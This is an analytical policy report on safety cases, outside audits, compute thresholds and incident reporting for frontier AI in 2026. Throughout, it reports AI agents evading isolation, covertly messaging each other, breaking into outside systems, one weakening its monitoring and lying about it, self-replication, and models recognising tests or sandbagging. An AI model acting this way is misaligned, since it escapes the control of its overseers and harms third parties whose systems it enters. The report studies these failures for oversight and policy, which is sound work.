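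Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like a safety case. The table uses the report's chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend).

| Part of a safety case | Purpose | Example from Anthropic's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer wants to establish | The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low |
| Argument | Why smaller claims add up to the main one | Eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities |
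| Evidence | Results that support each smaller claim | An alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, tests of the company's monitoring |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the argument to work | Anthropic has thought of the threats that matter |
| Remaining doubt | How the developer could still be wrong | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or change suddenly as they grow |

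The argument is often the hardest part to judge. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four supporting reasons, but words each one more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can together make a strong case if they do not share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned model has a 20% chance of getting past each of two checks. Its chance of getting past both is 4% if the checks are independent, but still 20% if the same trick defeats both. A model that can tell when it is being tested could weaken several of Anthropic's reasons at once, and the company lists this among the chapter's limitations.

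### Why tests alone are not enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, a developer who runs *n* independent tests has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no failures. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence after such a result is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms shows that, for small *p*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

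If 300 tests produce no failures, they show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. To show that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model that handles a billion requests would fail about 1,000 times.

A large developer could now run three million tests. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). With that many agents, three million hour-long tests would take 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Checking the results would take longer. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 25 years of full-time work. The developer would have to let another AI system do most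 of the checking, and would then need evidence that this system was reliable.

But the tests also have to be independent. A developer rarely has three million different situations to test, so it might write 3,000 and run each one 1,000 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given situation, the repetitions add nothing. The developer has then shown only that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a limit a thousand times weaker than three million independent tests would give.

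Agents can also affect each other's tests. During OpenAI's hacking evaluation in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated left each other messages by writing files to an internal server that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through this server, which led to the Hugging Face break-in. One agent's discovery could change what the others did, so counting each agent as a separate trial would have been wrong.

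The formula also fails when a model recognises tests, because the developer may learn little about real use from its behaviour in a million tests. METR (2026) raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers keep trying requests until they find one that works and then share it, rather than picking requests at random, so a failure that is extremely rare in testing can become common within a day.

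### OpenAI's review stages and training pauses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
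|---|---|---|
| Research | Inside a closed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | With staff, and with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment tests, filters against dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Release | With customers | Alignment tests, filters, investigation of abuse after the fact |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment methods are good enough yet to prevent harm on their own. It treats the move to internal use as a large change in risk, since the model can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its next models. Outside testers test only the most capable models, before release.

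The isolation failed on 20 September 2026. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured domain name system, the service that matches names on a network to addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

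OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, 日本時事新聞 reports. The central system that runs the models carries out the stop, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into an experiment. This speed would not have helped much in September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. A second, more important change stops the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The Venice signatories asked for similar checks, which would shut a model down once the assumptions of its safety case no longer hold.

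During the September pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but the company called that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI went further than the Venice signatories by applying the idea to training, since they had firmly requested it only for deployment.

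The pause was OpenAI's second in two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, attributes the earlier slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that a model called Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking in the company's safety policy. During that slowdown, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), began rewriting the whole policy.

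By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Astra had to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

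These pauses are the clearest sign that safety evidence can slow a developer down. They probably delayed at least one release, since models meant for customers lost two weeks of training. The length of any delay is hard to estimate without the original launch dates.

No outsider had to approve any of these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the Critical level, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its duties in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines a systemic risk by nearly the same death toll and damage as the California law. Those figures set how severe the harm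 has to be, but a quantitative safety case would also need a limit on its probability.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began with a trial run in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might sabotage its work or take other harmful actions on their own, and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Sam Bowman, the lead author, had signed the Venice statement a year earlier. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, the evaluator that later measured the speed of the company's research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but expressed reservations.

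Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now requires regular reports on the whole company. The first came out in February 2026, and METR reviewed it less favourably. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. Safety cases are supposed to let a reviewer accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it.

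The August report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the changes. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that a filter meant to catch dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had scored close to the maximum on the best tests.

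The eleven-month gap shows why the assumptions in a safety case need to be written down and rechecked. Even strong evidence that a filter works does not cover requests that never pass through it.

Anthropic expresses its overall findings in words, so an outsider can't tell how far apart "very low" and "low" are. "Low" could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, which many people would consider far too high, or one in a million, which they might accept. People would dispute the accuracy of any number, but Anthropic's board and its critics would at least be arguing about the same estimate.

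The policy gives the company's leaders, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over major advances in capability. The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the board and can order an outside review of a risk report. It had not ordered one for the August report, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Because the reports come out at set intervals, they cover several models at once and may appear after the decisions they should inform. The August report described the models as they stood on 15 July. According to AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026), it disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to sell. The company had also held back an early version of Mythos in April because of the model's hacking skills. Neither decision is known to have followed from a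 risk report.

### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For advanced AI research abilities, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" most directly in its release procedure, but it decides for itself whether the case is good enough.

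| Developer | What it quantifies | Who approves | Known effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The scale of a systemic harm and the time needed to stop a model; no overall probability of harm | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee | Two training pauses in 2026, which probably delayed at least one release |
| Anthropic | Individual indicators; the overall risk is in words | Company leaders and the board, with a role for the trust | None traced to a risk report |
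| Google DeepMind | Little; it defines the capability levels in words | Internal governance bodies | None known |

Much of this resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement and four months before the Venice one. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the result before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had stayed below them.

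Some companies had little left to do. OpenAI (2025) noted in its progress update for the Paris summit that it had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before the Seoul summit. Other companies wrote policies afterwards. METR found several common elements in these policies, including plans to halt development if a dangerous ability appeared before the safeguards were ready, and to test models in ways that don't underestimate what they can do.

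Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had just signed the Beijing statement, was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen. Zhipu is not on METR's list of companies with a published policy, and the open-weight framework it helped write in 2026 came more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside check of a developer so far at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but gave it free use of its models.

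METR also read a private version of the August risk report. In its November 2026 review of the chapter on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report differed on this point. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

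The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later estimate, based on test scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could tell from such figures whether the company was above or below 2. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed once the interval included it, which is roughly what placing the burden of proof on the developer means. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

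Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

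A detailed account of how to speed up AI research could bring on the danger that METR was studying, which is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public. It is a weaker reason to keep the evidence from a government, and the Venice signatories wanted developers to prove safety to "domestic authorities", not to the public. Anthropic could give the full version to an official body able to protect it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand it.

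METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR studied. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on that division. The check would have been valuable because a company's spending is harder to misrepresent than its priorities. The Beijing signatories had asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and without such a check outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic does.

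### How much access auditors get

The Venice signatories had wanted auditors to see developers' records. METR's access to Anthropic's records, staff and systems varied widely across three pieces of work in the second half of 2026.

| METR's work | Staff | Systems | Records | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | One interview | Ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning | Scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
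| Review of the misalignment chapter, October | None | None | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed, August to October | About fifteen interviews | Mainly data about the models | Extensive internal data and the private risk report | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the key evidence |

The September evaluation came at the right time but was fairly shallow. METR (2026) calls it preliminary. METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. The October review was shallower still. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as "relatively lightweight" and expect future work to have different terms, since Anthropic has announced wider access for evaluators. The assessment of research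 speed came closest to meeting the Venice request on staff and records, but it was not tied to a release, and METR published its review almost four months after the date that Anthropic's report described.

Anthropic has granted early access and deep access, but not both at once. An auditor would need both to challenge a safety case while the developer could still act on the findings.

METR's earlier work with OpenAI shows that even a little information from a developer can make tests more useful. Before GPT-5 was released in 2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained and tested the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A review of the model's reasoning, carried out by an AI, also suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

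In early 2026 METR extended this work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside their developers' control. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it had existed up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this. An audit with a follow-up visit would have established whether OpenAI had fixed them.

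Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. METR admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised their redactions. One member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR was open about both problems, but they will keep arising in a small field where auditors and developers compete for the same few experts.

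Laws could help by defining who counts as an auditor and what companies must show them. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed two California bills in September. One would set up a process for designating qualified assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI would prefer a federal rule. If developers no longer chose their own auditors, auditors would be less likely to lose future work over a critical report.

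### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies switched off some of their usual safeguards for these tests and published the results in August.

Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, though o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models, or better, in many of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

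A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also uses different tests, which can expose weaknesses that the developer's own tests miss. But the two companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to delay a release. They did not inspect each other's records or question each other's staff, and neither seems likely to let a rival do so. Two companies that test each other may also hold back criticism out of politeness.

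### Can anyone write a quantitative safety case?

Many engineers would say that the Venice signatories asked for something nobody can do yet. Aviation engineers can quantify the risk of engine failure because they understand the parts and have records from millions of flights. AI developers have neither that understanding nor comparable records. Each new model may behave in ways that earlier ones did not, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for not promising safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

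METR's work at Anthropic supports the objection. After eleven weeks with extensive data, METR would not have been surprised by a research speed-up of either 1.3 times or 3 times, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Estimating the chance that a model causes a catastrophe is harder than measuring research speed, so a company that claimed to know that chance to within a factor of ten would probably be overconfident.

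The same difficulty affects OpenAI's latest proposal. In a company post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. They suggested that the first check cover how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

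One reply is that a safety case can be useful without a reliable number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers could use one to explain how they followed their own safety policy, including the parts that depend on judgement. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, as METR did in February. This is a sensible defence of what companies do now, but it leaves the quantitative part of the Venice request unmet.

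Supporters of formal guarantees go further and want to prove safety mathematically. Their best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including two IDAIS founders, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under this proposal, researchers first write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI system can affect, then specify which outcomes count as unsafe. A verifier then checks a proof that the system cannot cause those outcomes, or that the probability of it causing them stays below a stated limit.

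A proof covers every case in the mathematical model, so the developer no longer needs three million tests. A much simpler program can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it. Such proofs can be extremely long and used to be hard to find, but finding them is less of a problem now that AI agents can solve questions as hard as Navier–Stokes.

The mathematical model is harder to get right. In the case of OpenAI's September escape, a proof that no agent could reach the internet would have failed if the mathematical model had left out the domain name system. And a computer network is one of the easier things to describe. To prove that a chatbot will never help anyone make a weapon, researchers would have to define what counts as help and model what a person might do with each answer, which nobody knows how to do.

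Formal guarantees are therefore most promising for the systems around a model, such as the network that contains it and the switch that turns it off. A developer could prove that these systems work under stated assumptions, while still testing the model itself and monitoring it in use. The resulting safety case would combine proofs with weaker evidence, and its conclusion would be no more certain than its weakest step. For a general-purpose model, that step will probably be the developer's judgement of how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

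## Model registration, incident reporting and an international coordinating body

A regulator cannot demand a safety case for a model it has never heard of, or respond to an escape that nobody reports. The Venice signatories therefore also proposed a set of emergency measures, which IDAIS calls "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions". The measures form a chain:

1. Developers register their most powerful models and largest training runs with a national authority.
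2. The authority receives reports of incidents.
3. Governments agree in advance on tripwires, which are events or measurements that require a response.
4. If a model sets off a tripwire, the authorities carry out a contingency plan that they have already agreed with other countries.
5. An international body brings the national authorities together, aligns their rules and audits them. A country that falls short can lose access to foreign markets.

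The signatories gave no example of a tripwire, but one could be a model copying itself to a rented computer in another country. The developer would tell its own authority, which would look the model up in the register to see what it can do and who else has the weights. The authority would then warn its foreign counterpart, which would order the hosting company to switch the computer off. Without the register, officials would lose time finding out what had escaped, and they might not hear of the escape for months if developers had no duty to report it.

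The signatories meant these measures as a first stage. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime that could prevent anyone from developing a model that posed a global catastrophic risk.

### Compute thresholds

The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) based registration on a model's capability alone and covered its "creation, sale or use". The Beijing statement also allowed compute as a trigger. IDAIS added that registration should give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

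Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian one of 10²⁶.

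Compute appeals to regulators because developers know in advance how much a training run will use and would struggle to hide it. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer that wants to finish in about three months needs 30,000 of these chips, a large building and a lot of electricity.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must tell the government |
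|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | No notice of a training run; the main duties concern published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California |
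| President Biden's executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training runs, the security of the weights and red-teaming results; owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them |
| President Trump's executive order of June 2026 | A score on a classified hacking benchmark | Nothing, unless it volunteers |
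| China's filing rules | None; they cover public services that could shape opinion | File an assessment before launch |

Biden's order came closest to the registration proposal, because it covered training runs as well as the data centres that the Oxford signatories wanted governments to monitor. Biden signed it the day before the organisers released the Oxford statement, so the statement almost certainly did not influence it. Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office.

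The EU now has the nearest equivalent. Developers plan their computing power long before a training run ends, so they can notify the Commission while the model is still in training, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. But a notification doesn't let the Commission stop the training run. The powers the Beijing signatories wanted mostly become available once the model is on the market.

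### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave regulators good reason to doubt California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

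If California counts operations as Kaplan does, most of those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic has no legal duty to publish the report that the law requires for each new frontier model. The company publishes long documents about its models anyway, but a less forthcoming developer with equally efficient methods could publish nothing. A register that used the same threshold would omit some of the strongest models in the world.

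The problem grows each year as algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and after about 15 months it will fall below the European threshold too. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models as well as the dangerous ones.

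Some models that worried researchers fell below both thresholds. The Fudan team reported that agents built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B had copied themselves. By the same formula, training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the Llama model and 8 × 10²⁴ for the Qwen model. Neither would have appeared in a register based on compute alone, although the Beijing signatories had put self-replication first on their list.

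Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, weakens the link further. The developer gets some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all of its training, so a count of the operations used to train the new model can leave out most of the work that went into the stronger one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale. China called the accusation groundless.

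Training compute also does not measure how many copies of a model run at once. Lim and Kok put the number of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face at 700, and that many agents can try far more than one can.

Compute is still a useful measure. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it is the only one of these measures that an official can check before training starts. The EU also allows some correction to its threshold, since the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none.

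### What a capability threshold would need

A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the signatories' purpose better, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A developer could use test scores to decide whether to register a finished model, but would need some other trigger for registering a training run.

One solution would be to base registration on the developer's previous model. If that model came close to a red line, the developer would have to register its next large training run, regardless of the planned compute. The developer would then test the new model at intervals during training and report when the model crossed the capability threshold. This rule could miss developers with no earlier model, so a compute threshold would still be useful.

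The tests would have to be the same for everyone, because two companies can get different scores from equally capable models if one gives its model better tools or more attempts. Officials would also need to run some tests themselves, because a developer has an interest in a low score and a model might underperform on purpose. And someone would have to replace the questions as models master them.

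The American order of June 2026 comes closest, because the NSA applies one hacking benchmark to every model that developers submit. But it covers only one of the five red lines, and foreign governments can't align their rules with a threshold they aren't allowed to see.

### Who has to report an incident

Incidents are no longer rare. Besides the cases already described at OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists one at Google. The duty to report incidents varies considerably by place.

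| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
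| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a new state office | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules, November 2025 | Network operators, to the CAC or another regulator | Fairly serious cyber incidents, whether or not AI was involved | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

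Washington has no general rule of this kind for AI developers, and neither has London.

The Australian case is a good test of incident-reporting rules. According to *Information Age*, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Most data breach laws require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it cannot report one it has not noticed. The company responsible for the agent was overseas, in the United States.

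California's law would probably not have helped. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm meets the law's definition of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach had minor direct effects and probably met neither condition. Even if it had counted, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in California, with no duty to tell the Australian government. The same gap exists in Europe, where the reports go to Brussels.

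The Philadelphia case was less serious, but it shows another weakness of legal reporting deadlines, which generally start when the developer learns of an incident. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). If Anthropic took two months to notice the tip, a 72-hour rule would still have let two months and three days pass before the police were told.

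Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so it may well fall below California's compute threshold and outside the reporting duty. Even if the duty did cover it, a false tip to the police would not count as a critical safety incident. Excluding such minor incidents may be reasonable, since an emergency office that received a report of every odd action by every agent would soon start ignoring the reports. But minor incidents can reveal a fault before it causes a major one, which is why airlines report near misses.

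SB 53 treats one kind of near miss as an incident. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then lied about it might qualify, though OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher.

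The Venice signatories suggested central databases of incidents and continuous automated monitoring of models, which would speed up detection. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs a public database of AI incidents. The database draws on news reports, so it couldn't have warned Australia about a break-in that no journalist knew about.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

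Developers in both the United States and China have AI agents that could cause trouble abroad. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok report that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In May, Trump and Xi had discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it.

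The two presidents approved both ideas later that week, during Xi's state visit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them as the seventh item. The governments agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with a session in November, and on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

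Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Two months later, Bessent wanted either side to be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

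Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two countries only to accept that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other first. Sun wants named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side can find out quickly what happened and whether the other side intended it.

Suppose OpenAI's swarm had broken into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the American government was behind it. A message from Washington explaining the accident could prevent a retaliatory attack if those officials read and believed it. But in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

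The US government can also share only the incidents it knows about. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the scheme doesn't include the private sector. Without a federal reporting requirement, the government depends on companies to report their own incidents voluntarily. China's four-hour rule probably gives Beijing better information about serious cyber incidents on Chinese networks, though it wasn't written for AI agents that escape a laboratory and attack someone abroad.

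Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that leaders can produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Neither the American testing center nor China's CnAISDA fully meets that description.

### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

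The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general and mentions neither the military agreement nor the incident channel. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and for AI to remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", among other things. At the regional summit in the city that day, Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

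| Venice proposal | US–China arrangements in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration and disclosure of models | None |
| Incident reporting | A channel, with no public definition of an incident and no deadline |
| Tripwires | None made public |
| Contingency plans | None made public for AI; a separate military memorandum is planned |
| An international body | A dialogue between two governments |

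The military understanding is valuable if both sides keep to it, but it covers how armies use AI, while the Venice measures cover what to do when a model escapes or someone misuses it. So Shenzhen added political support but few practical mechanisms. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had set a low standard for the leaders in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), saying they only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. They have now met that standard, and they can work on the details in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

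### Bodies that test, set standards or talk

No single organisation does everything the Venice signatories wanted from their international body, but several do parts of the work.

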